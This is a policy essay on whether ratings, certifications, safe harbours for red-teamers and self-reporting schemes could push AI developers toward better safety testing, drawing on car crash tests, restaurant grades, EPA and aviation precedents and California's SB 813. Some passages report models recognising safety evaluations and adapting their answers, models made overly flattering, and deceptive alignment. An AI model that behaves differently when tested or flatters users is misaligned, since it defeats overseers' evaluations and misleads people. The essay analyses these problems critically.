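Because a rating rewards passing, developers are tempted to pick a weak test, so someone independent of them has to choose and run the test. The score must also predict harm outside the test, or companies will spend money raising a meaningless score. Buyers have to care about that harm, and they may not if most of the victims would be strangers. Once nearly every product gets the top score, the rater has to make the test harder so that the rating still helps buyers choose.

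### What crash tests achieved

Car crash tests come closest to meeting all these conditions. The US government began its rating programme in 1978, crashing new cars into a wall at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the legal safety standard's test. In 1993 it began to summarise the results as one to five stars. Euro NCAP, which several European governments and motoring organisations support, published its first ratings in 1997. A Volvo earned four stars within months, although manufacturers had complained that the criteria were too severe for any car to do so.

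American car insurers fund a third programme, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Insurers pay out less when crashes injure fewer people, so they have a reason to want tests that work. The IIHS usually buys its test cars from dealers, which stops a manufacturer from sending it a specially strengthened one.

Cars with better scores protect people better in real crashes. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994) examined crashes between a car with a good score and a car of similar weight with a poor one, and found that the driver of the better-scoring car was 20% to 25% less likely to die. This is a strong design because both drivers were in the same crash. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) used a similar method on Swedish crashes and found that cars with three or four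 stars had about a 30% lower risk of severe or fatal injury than cars with two stars or no rating.

The IIHS has studied its own tests in the same way. The figures below come from its *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* and its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

| Test | Good ratings at the start | Good ratings later | Driver's risk of death, good rating compared with poor |
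|---|---|---|---|
| Side (2003) | About 20% | Almost all | 70% lower in crashes on the driver's side |
| Small overlap (2012) | About 10% | Almost all | 12% lower in all frontal crashes |

In the small overlap test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with 25% of its width, as if its front corner had struck a tree. Such crashes often miss the car's main front structure. The 12% figure covers all frontal crashes because federal databases don't identify small overlap crashes. An earlier IIHS study found that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of vehicles with good ratings in an older test. If the same share applies here and the whole benefit comes from small overlap crashes, the risk of death in those crashes would be about 48% lower.

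Cars with the top two grades were almost equally safe. Cars rated acceptable had an 11% lower risk than those rated poor, and cars rated marginal had a 5% lower risk. The IIHS adjusted for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. But cars with good ratings were probably newer on average, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

### Strengthening only the tested side

A score can predict safety even if publishing it has no effect on car designs, which might have improved anyway. A study of the small overlap rating's main weakness provides the best evidence that the rating changed designs.

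At first the IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles since the test began, and that nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. When the institute crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side, only one performed well enough for a good rating. Three were acceptable, two were marginal and the Toyota RAV4 was poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and a door came open.

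The difference suggests that manufacturers were responding to the rating, since they would probably have strengthened both sides of their cars if they had been doing it for general reasons. The IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, so their choice wasn't entirely cynical.

Inspectors couldn't have found the problem by looking, since two of the SUVs appeared the same on both sides but performed very differently, probably because the manufacturer had used stronger or slightly thicker material on one side. However, two of the SUVs did about as well on the passenger's side as on the driver's side when the IIHS repeated an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. The institute attributed this to other organisations running that test in countries where drivers sit on the right, so a car sold worldwide has to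 pass on both sides. It is therefore harder for manufacturers to design only for the test when several raters use slightly different ones.

The IIHS added a passenger-side crash test in 2017. From the 2018 model year, a car needed a good or acceptable result in this test to win the institute's top award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. Two-thirds of 2017 models already had good driver-side ratings, according to *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*. By 2023, nearly every vehicle the institute tested had good ratings on both sides.

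Revising a test can also reveal how closely manufacturers had designed for the old one. Twenty small SUVs had good ratings in the original side test, but only one kept that rating when the IIHS hit them with a heavier barrier at a higher speed.

### Restaurant grades and the missing health benefit

Restaurant hygiene grades show how easily a rating can get credit for reducing harm. In January 1998, two months after a hidden-camera television report on dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began issuing grade cards for restaurants to put in their windows. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the scores.

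*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's score made no difference to its revenue before the cards were introduced, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

Jin and Leslie pointed out that scores might have risen because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business. The fall in hospital admissions was essential to the argument because it pointed to cleaner kitchens.

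Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the 20% figure but found that it didn't hold up. A large salmonella outbreak in Southern California had peaked around 1994, and illness was falling across the region when the cards arrived. The original data began in 1995 and missed the peak. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same "effect" when they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading. The original model had also assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When the researchers corrected this and used a control group that accounted for the outbreak, the effect disappeared.

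In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have had effects beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding just two earlier years of data removes the effect, and that effects on neighbouring counties would also undermine the original comparison. Handan-Nader and Ho's case is stronger, because the outbreak explains the fall in every county, while the grades can explain it only if they also affected other counties.

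Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Customers may well have responded to the grades, and restaurants may have worked to improve them. But without the health data, the higher scores can't show whether the food became safer. By 2019, nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grading. Somebody had cited the finding on illness in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

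### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

Certified websites can also be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices for a fee. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked these sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up to websites and downloaded their programs to look for junk mail and spyware. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, also by Edelman, reports that among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

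A seal is informative only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

that is, if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. Edelman reports that it revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. TRUSTe depended on fees from the companies it certified, so strictness would have cost it money. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did carry some positive information.

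TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because if unusually bad sites apply, certification could improve each of them and still leave the group worse than average. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's data covered spam and spyware more than the privacy rules TRUSTe enforced. But shoppers who saw the seal probably didn't distinguish between privacy and those other problems.

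### Awards for companies that were already good

Selection works in the opposite direction when a programme admits only good companies. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs the Voluntary Protection Programs for workplaces with excellent safety records. Members get a flag. They also avoid routine inspections, according to the Office of Senator Murray's *Worker Safety Program Expanded by Bush Administration Not Effective, GAO Reports*. Members' injury rates are on average 50% below the industry average, which OSHA has cited as evidence that the programme works, according to Safety+Health's *GAO report prompts OSHA to evaluate its Voluntary Protection Programs*.

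A workplace can join the programme only if its injury rate is already below the industry average. If five workplaces of equal size have one, two, three, four and five injuries a year per 100 workers, the average is three. If the two safest join, their average is 1.5, which is 50% below the industry average before the programme has had any effect.

*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, found that OSHA hadn't assessed the programme's effect on injuries. OSHA had paid a consulting firm to study this, but GAO judged the result unreliable because of design flaws and low response rates. Some workplaces had stayed in the programme after their standards slipped, and OSHA's regional offices didn't always follow up when injury rates rose. A convincing study of the programme's effect would compare workplaces that barely qualified with ones that barely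 missed qualifying.

The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987, has the same problem. It carries no cash prize, but companies have worked hard to win it. Arbel cites a government-commissioned estimate, from a 2011 study by the economists Albert Link and John Scott, that the programme's benefits were about 820 times its costs. Link and Scott surveyed organisations that had applied for the award. These applicants had chosen to invest in quality and would probably have made some of the same improvements without an award. The true ratio could be much lower and still be impressive, but a survey of applicants can't show how much lower. The award was also based more on management methods than on their results. The Wallace Company, a Texas distributor of pipes and valves, won in 1990 and filed for bankruptcy about two years later.

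Arbel proposes a similar presidential medal for AI safety, which would honour perhaps three organisations a year at a White House ceremony. Winners would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools, which could spread useful methods cheaply. But if only the nine leading developers competed and nobody won twice, all of them would have a medal within three years. To keep the medal scarce, the judges would have to be willing to withhold it.

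### What AI scorecards measure

The best-known AI scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades companies rather than products. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas, based on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, relies on public documents, existing benchmark results and a survey of the companies. It acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A company could therefore get a better grade by making a false claim, as could the defence contractors that scored their own security.

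One of the six areas, risk assessment, is mostly about evaluation. Its indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders before release. The other areas include governance, existing harms and disclosure. Other indicators include whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company can therefore test carefully and still lose marks for its views on policy.

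Better testing has a limited effect on the overall grade, which is the average of the six areas. Anthropic scores 2.66 overall and OpenAI 2.28, a gap of 0.38. If OpenAI raised its risk assessment grade from a C+ to an A+, it would gain at most

(4.3 − 2.3)/6 = 0.33

and would still be second. A buyer who wants to know which developer tests best should look at the grade for that area, where OpenAI already leads.

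Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests products directly. Its *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index based on five evaluations. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would rank first. Four of the evaluations are public, and the company developed the fifth to check whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used.

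The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons or the sexual abuse of children. It leaves out bias, privacy and manipulation, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. When Artificial Analysis introduced the index, it cited recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing a goal. But refusing a harmful request is a different skill from carrying out a harmless one safely, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would avoid such incidents. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, were among the partners that helped draw up the index's list of risks.

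Existing certificates mostly assess how organisations manage AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard of this kind. An auditor checks whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, but doesn't have to establish that any particular model is safe. Arbel's proposed certificate for AI products would go much further, covering two properties for which there is no agreed test yet: resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developer's aims, and whether people can interpret the system's core reasoning.

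Arbel also proposes a public leaderboard showing which organisations solve recognised safety challenges first, and argues that companies can't reliably fake the achievements needed to top it. TRUSTe's seal gives reason to doubt this, although a seal from a lax certifier is much easier to get than first place in a hard test. Arbel concedes that many scores track general ability, and a race to be first on those would also favour the most capable developers.

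### Tuning, test recognition and updates

Car makers know how the IIHS will crash their cars, but this makes the ratings only slightly less reliable, because a car can pass only if the part being tested is actually strong. An AI developer can train a model on the questions in a known test, and the model may learn little beyond those questions. For example, a model might refuse 99% of the harmful requests in a public test but only 80% of new requests of the same kind. A buyer who saw only the test result would expect one harmful request in 100 to get through, when the rate for new requests was one in five.

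A rater can check for this by writing new questions, keeping them secret, and comparing scores on the old and new questions. But most leading models run on the developer's own computers, so the developer receives every question the rater sends. The rater therefore needs either the developer's agreement not to keep the questions or train on them, or a steady supply of new ones.

Companies can also submit a version of a model that differs from the one they release. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena's public leaderboard. It ranked second, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The leaderboard didn't test safety, but a safety rating would have the same weakness if it accepted versions that developers had picked specially for the rating.

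A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More recently, OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news digest.

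Volkswagen's diesel cars had a cruder form of this ability to detect tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had installed software that detected an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while driving. An AI rater could similarly compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use, if the developer shared usage records with personal details removed. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote for the purpose, an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

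Finally, a rating can go out of date within days. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and published its grades in July, and Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5, between those dates. Developers also update models without renaming them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT after a few days because the update had made the model too flattering. Raters therefore need to name the exact version they tested and, like government buyers, retest after each update.

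Open models raise a further problem because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Artificial Analysis tests these models without the separate filters that companies often add, but tests closed models through the developer's own service. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined criminal could do, but it is less useful to a bank that plans to run an open model with its own filters.

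### Have ratings changed what developers do?

Meta's conduct on LMArena suggests that developers will work hard to raise a score that customers watch. There is much less evidence that they do the same for safety scores. Meta is the most promising case. It failed the first Future of Life Institute index in 2024, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. It got a D in the winter 2025 edition and a D+ in summer 2026, after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But several developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so the law may explain Meta's improvement better than the grades do.

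Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta improved its overall grade, while four got worse grades and three stayed the same. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one expert, so the lower grades don't show that the index made companies less careful. Still, the four highest-ranked developers had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as the voluntary safety system starting to erode. Some of the companies said that their decision to pause would depend on what competitors did, which evidently mattered more to them than a C+ grade.

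The index has led to some disclosure. Five companies answered its 35 questions on topics such as outside testing and whistleblower protection, and the institute published their answers. Companies that expect a bad grade have less reason to cooperate. Mistral didn't respond and came last. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told AFP the framework didn't suit its approach to developing AI. xAI had responded for every previous edition but didn't for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

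Car makers can't avoid a crash rating this way, because the IIHS can buy their cars. Artificial Analysis can likewise test any publicly sold model without the developer's help. It can't do the same for a model that a company uses only internally or releases to a few chosen customers, and developers have recently restricted some of their most capable models in this way.

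## Legal protection for finding and reporting faults

An outside tester usually needs an account to reach a leading model, and the developer can close that account. A developer that tests its own model worries instead about the cost of knowing about a fault, such as a fine or a lost lawsuit. This cost is D in the first section's inequality.

Governments and developers can reduce the legal risk of finding and reporting faults by promising not to punish people who do so. The promise requires little public money, but it may prevent an injured person from suing or let a careless company escape a fine it deserved.

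### Why outside researchers hold back

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not ask a model to do, and its terms of service let it close the accounts of customers who break the policy, or sue them. Red-teamers have to break such policies because they can only find out whether a chatbot will help with fraud by asking it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this work, even when the tester had good intentions. The paper also reports that good-faith researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney.

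Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator plagiarised existing images. The company gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. In its terms at the time, Midjourney warned users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

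Researchers also risk being sued under America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, so breaking a website's terms is probably not enough on its own to violate it, but a researcher who tricks a model past its safeguards can't be sure what a court would decide. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

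Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other faults in AI systems. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because the evidence suggested that the real obstacles were account bans and terms of service.

A ban is also much more likely than a lawsuit. Suppose a researcher expects a 10% chance of a ban that would waste $20,000 of work, and a 0.1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $300,000 to defend. The expected costs are $2,000 and $300, so a promise not to sue would remove only 13% of the total. Most people give a ruinous lawsuit more weight than its expected cost, but the promise would still leave much of the problem in place.

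Nobody has measured how much AI research these threats prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and other testers, and they acknowledge that this leaves out anyone who gave up. Computer security has somewhat better evidence. In a 2015 survey by a working group convened by the US Commerce Department, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. These answers are only indirect evidence of how researchers behave.

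The threats may also lead researchers to look for the wrong faults. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers have a reason to choose milder attacks, or to test text when testing images would reveal more. Most outside research in early 2024 focused on Meta's Llama models, which people could download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely. A developer that banned testers promptly could therefore expect fewer embarrassing discoveries, even if its model was no safer.

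### Promises not to sue and not to ban

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects someone from legal or contractual penalties if they meet stated conditions. Longpre and colleagues want developers to offer both a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, the developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers. It treats their work as authorised under the computer-misuse law, makes no claim under Section 1201, and waives any terms that prohibit the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the developer will make known that the research was in good faith.

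The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, offers an appeal to those it suspends by mistake, and reinstates them if they win. It also promises not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. In return, researchers test only the systems the policy covers, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

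Under the proposal, the developer would not be the only judge of good faith, because a researcher could defend the work in court by showing that it followed the published rules. When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over this question, so a researcher who embarrassed either company had to trust it not to reverse its decision.

The objection that criminals will claim to be researchers is weak against the legal safe harbour, because a court looks at what the person did, and someone who used a model to steal money would fail the conditions. It is stronger against the technical safe harbour, because the developer has to decide whether to leave an account open while the requests are still coming in, and a researcher testing whether a model helps make a weapon sends the same requests as someone who wants one.

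Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse through the researchers' accounts. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The proposal moves the decision away from the developer but favours researchers at well-known institutions, and the artist who tested Midjourney might not have qualified. The alternative, an independent appeal after a suspension, is open to everyone but lets the developer interrupt the research first.

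A developer cannot give researchers immunity from criminal law. In some places, generating certain images is a crime even when done as a test, so only the state can protect a researcher who checks whether a model produces them.

### What researchers can rely on now

The US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers those who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

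The policy fits some AI testing poorly. A researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal another user's messages has clearly found a security flaw, but one who gets it to encourage self-harm may not have. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) points out that Congress has encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. The department has since started to address this gap itself by revising its vulnerability disclosure framework (Federal News Network, *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*). The framework advises organisations on how to receive reports of flaws, so companies would still have to adopt it.

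Developers' own promises have the same gap. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven developers Longpre and colleagues examined gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. After reading an early draft of their paper, OpenAI did extend its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks but made no explicit legal promises.

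In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. It covers research into a model's behaviour, unintended outputs and ways around its safeguards, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. But it applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model could therefore protect people who test the bank's own software, but couldn't promise that the model's developer wouldn't take action against them.

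Researchers with legal protection may still not know where to send a report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs and include a safe harbour, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone affected, since attacks on one model often work on others.

A working demonstration of the shared system now exists. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more. Their system, FLARE-AI, asks for up to 30 pieces of information, six of them required, and prepares one report for all the relevant developers, security agencies and incident databases. So far, only a few organisations receive reports from it directly.

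Some AI flaws will be hard to handle through delayed publication because the developer can't fully repair them. In ordinary software, 90 days is usually enough to write a patch, and publishing the details afterwards does limited damage. But an AI developer may block one wording of a successful attack and leave many variants that still work, and nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. A delay therefore improves safety less, while keeping the flaw secret indefinitely leaves customers unaware of it.

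### Waiving fines for companies that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers companies a large discount on fines if they look for their own violations and report them. Its audit policy took effect in 1996, and the agency revised it in 2000. To get the full discount, a company must:

- find the violation through an audit or another systematic check
- find it voluntarily, and not through monitoring the law already requires
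- report it in writing within 21 days
- report it before the agency or a plaintiff has begun to uncover it
- correct it, usually within 60 days, and repair any damage
- take steps to prevent it from happening again
- have no similar violation at the same site in the previous three years, and no pattern of them across its sites in the previous five
- have caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and broken no existing order
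- cooperate with the agency

EPA fines have two parts. One takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the law, and the other punishes the violation according to its seriousness. A company that meets all nine conditions pays none of the punitive part, and one that meets all but the first pays a quarter of it. The agency can still recover the savings, because companies would otherwise profit from breaking the law for years and then confessing. It won't recommend criminal charges against a company that qualifies, although it may still pursue individual managers.

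Suppose a company saved E by breaking the law, the punitive fine is G, and the chance that the agency catches it is q. If it reports itself and meets every condition, it pays E. If it stays silent, it expects to pay q(E + G). It therefore gains from reporting only if

q > E/(E + G)

If the company saved $200,000 by not buying equipment and would face a $500,000 punitive fine, it will report only if the chance of getting caught is above 29%. If it failed to file a form, saving $2,000 and risking a $30,000 fine, the threshold is about 6%. The cost of fixing the problem raises both thresholds. The policy should therefore produce more reports of missing paperwork than of missing equipment, and more reports where inspectors are active.

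The evidence supports both predictions. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported under the policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and often concerned reporting and record-keeping. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or enforcement, so the offer of leniency depends on the threat of punishment to attract reports.

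*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) tested whether companies can get inspectors to overlook large faults by confessing to small ones. Inspectors did shift their attention away from companies that had reported themselves, but those companies also improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter scrutiny seems to have been deserved on average. Because these companies chose to report, the study can't show that the same leniency would improve a company that had no intention of policing itself.

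An AI version of this policy would do little at present, because regulators rarely fine developers for faults in their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act allows fines of up to $1m per violation. In the first section's invented example, waiving a fine of that size would raise the value of the $3m test to the developer only from $1.6m to $1.62m, because the test has a 2% chance of finding a fault. Most of D comes from customers and plaintiffs, and an agency can't waive their lawsuits.

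Many American states went further than the EPA and let companies keep their environmental audits secret in court. Secrecy lowers D much more than a waived fine does, but it can deprive an injured neighbour of the best evidence that a factory knew about a leak. The EPA has opposed such laws and prefers to reduce fines for violations that companies disclose.

### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner on its way to Washington misread their approach instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

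The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports. NASA's analysts read each report, may call the sender for more details, and then remove anything that would identify the people involved. The sender gets a dated slip as proof of filing.

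The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes, which the system doesn't keep confidential. It may still learn of a violation another way and record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional, the pilot filed a report within ten days, and the FAA hasn't found them in violation in the previous five years. The protection also excludes mistakes that show a pilot isn't competent to fly.

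NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. When a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart or a badly marked runway, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it.

The reports can show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is. If pilots send 50 reports of separate mix-ups at one airport, there were at least 50, assuming the reports are accurate. If the number rises to 100 the next year, the mix-ups may have doubled, or pilots may have become twice as likely to report them. The promise of leniency also affects which mistakes NASA hears about, since pilots have the most to gain from filing when they think a controller noticed. The reports also can't show how many accidents the system has prevented. Deaths on U.S. airlines have fallen greatly since 1976, but aircraft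 also gained better warnings of mountains and other planes over that period.

AI has the beginnings of something similar. METR has studied incidents that developers reported to it privately and, like NASA, it can't fine anyone. Anonymity would be much harder to achieve, though. A typical airliner report could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and the details of an incident would often reveal which one was involved. An AI reporting system would probably have to protect those who report by legally limiting how regulators and plaintiffs could use the reports, rather than by removing names.

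It would also have to guard against abuse by companies. A separate FAA programme lets airlines, rather than individual staff, avoid fines by disclosing violations and correcting them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used it to disclose that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. With an FAA supervisor's knowledge, it then kept flying passengers on them for more than a week. Later inspections found cracks in six of the planes. After two FAA inspectors complained and Congress investigated, the agency proposed a $10.2m fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5m. The rules already required Southwest to correct the violation, but the official in charge didn't enforce them.

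### From a shield against lawsuits to a piece of evidence

California considered offering AI developers a much larger reward, protection from liability for injuries their products cause. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given defendants an *affirmative defence*, which defeats a claim even when the plaintiff proves it. The defence would have covered claims for personal injury and property damage but not intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

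The committee's staff described this as near-total immunity for developers and others. In their example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can't sue the company or the developer. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry, and the attorney general would have had no power to change a certifier's plan.

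In response to these concerns, McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a *rebuttable presumption*. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the plaintiff introduced evidence to the contrary. This was a much smaller benefit than it sounds, because a plaintiff alleging negligence normally has to produce such evidence anyway. The presumption also covered only developers, so the car company in the example would have lost its protection.

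By January 2026 the bill had lost the presumption too. It now proposed a state commission to designate certifiers, renamed *independent verification organisations*, but offered certified developers no legal benefit. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records a complaint from TechNet, a technology trade group that had also opposed the 2025 version, that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". In July McNerney restored a small legal benefit by accepting a clause that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the clause among mostly technical amendments.

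The Senate gave the bill final approval 37–0, according to *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

### What the final law offers

The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to undergo an audit or hire an independent verification organisation. A plaintiff also cannot win merely by showing that a developer failed to follow a standard under the law.

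An applicant for the designation can be a person, partnership, university, nonprofit or company that audits AI for others. It must show California's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise in assessing the risks of AI and choosing suitable ways to measure them. The agency must also consider whether the applicant employs qualified staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The agency originally had until 1 January 2028 to write the detailed criteria, but the governor has since brought the deadline forward by executive order. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation over problems such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

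A developer may pay the organisation that assesses it, at reasonable market rates. The payment can't depend on the result, so a bonus for a favourable report would break the rule. But the organisation still has an incentive to please the developer, who can hire someone else next year.

The law gives little guidance on how much an audit should count in court. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the clause's exact meaning unclear but suggests that judges may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, whatever its result, and doesn't specify which side this helps. A developer that fixed everything its auditor found would want the jury to see the report, but if it had ignored a warning, the plaintiff would want the jury to see it even more. An audit can therefore raise D for a developer that doesn't intend to act on the findings.

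The audit must also follow a standard that officials identify under the law, and they haven't identified one yet. The law defines an AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An auditor might meet this definition by checking that the developer had a red-teaming procedure and followed it, without attacking the model. Whether the law leads to more red-teaming will depend heavily on the standards.

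### Was the stronger protection worth keeping?

The best argument for the original defence is that a voluntary scheme needs a reward large enough to attract volunteers. The academics and civil society experts who supported the 2025 bill argued that specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency, and that developers would gain legal clarity. Lawsuits come late, if at all. A victim may be unable to prove which model caused the harm, and a developer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. If lawsuits give developers little reason to prevent such disasters, the state loses little by giving them up in exchange for a demanding test.

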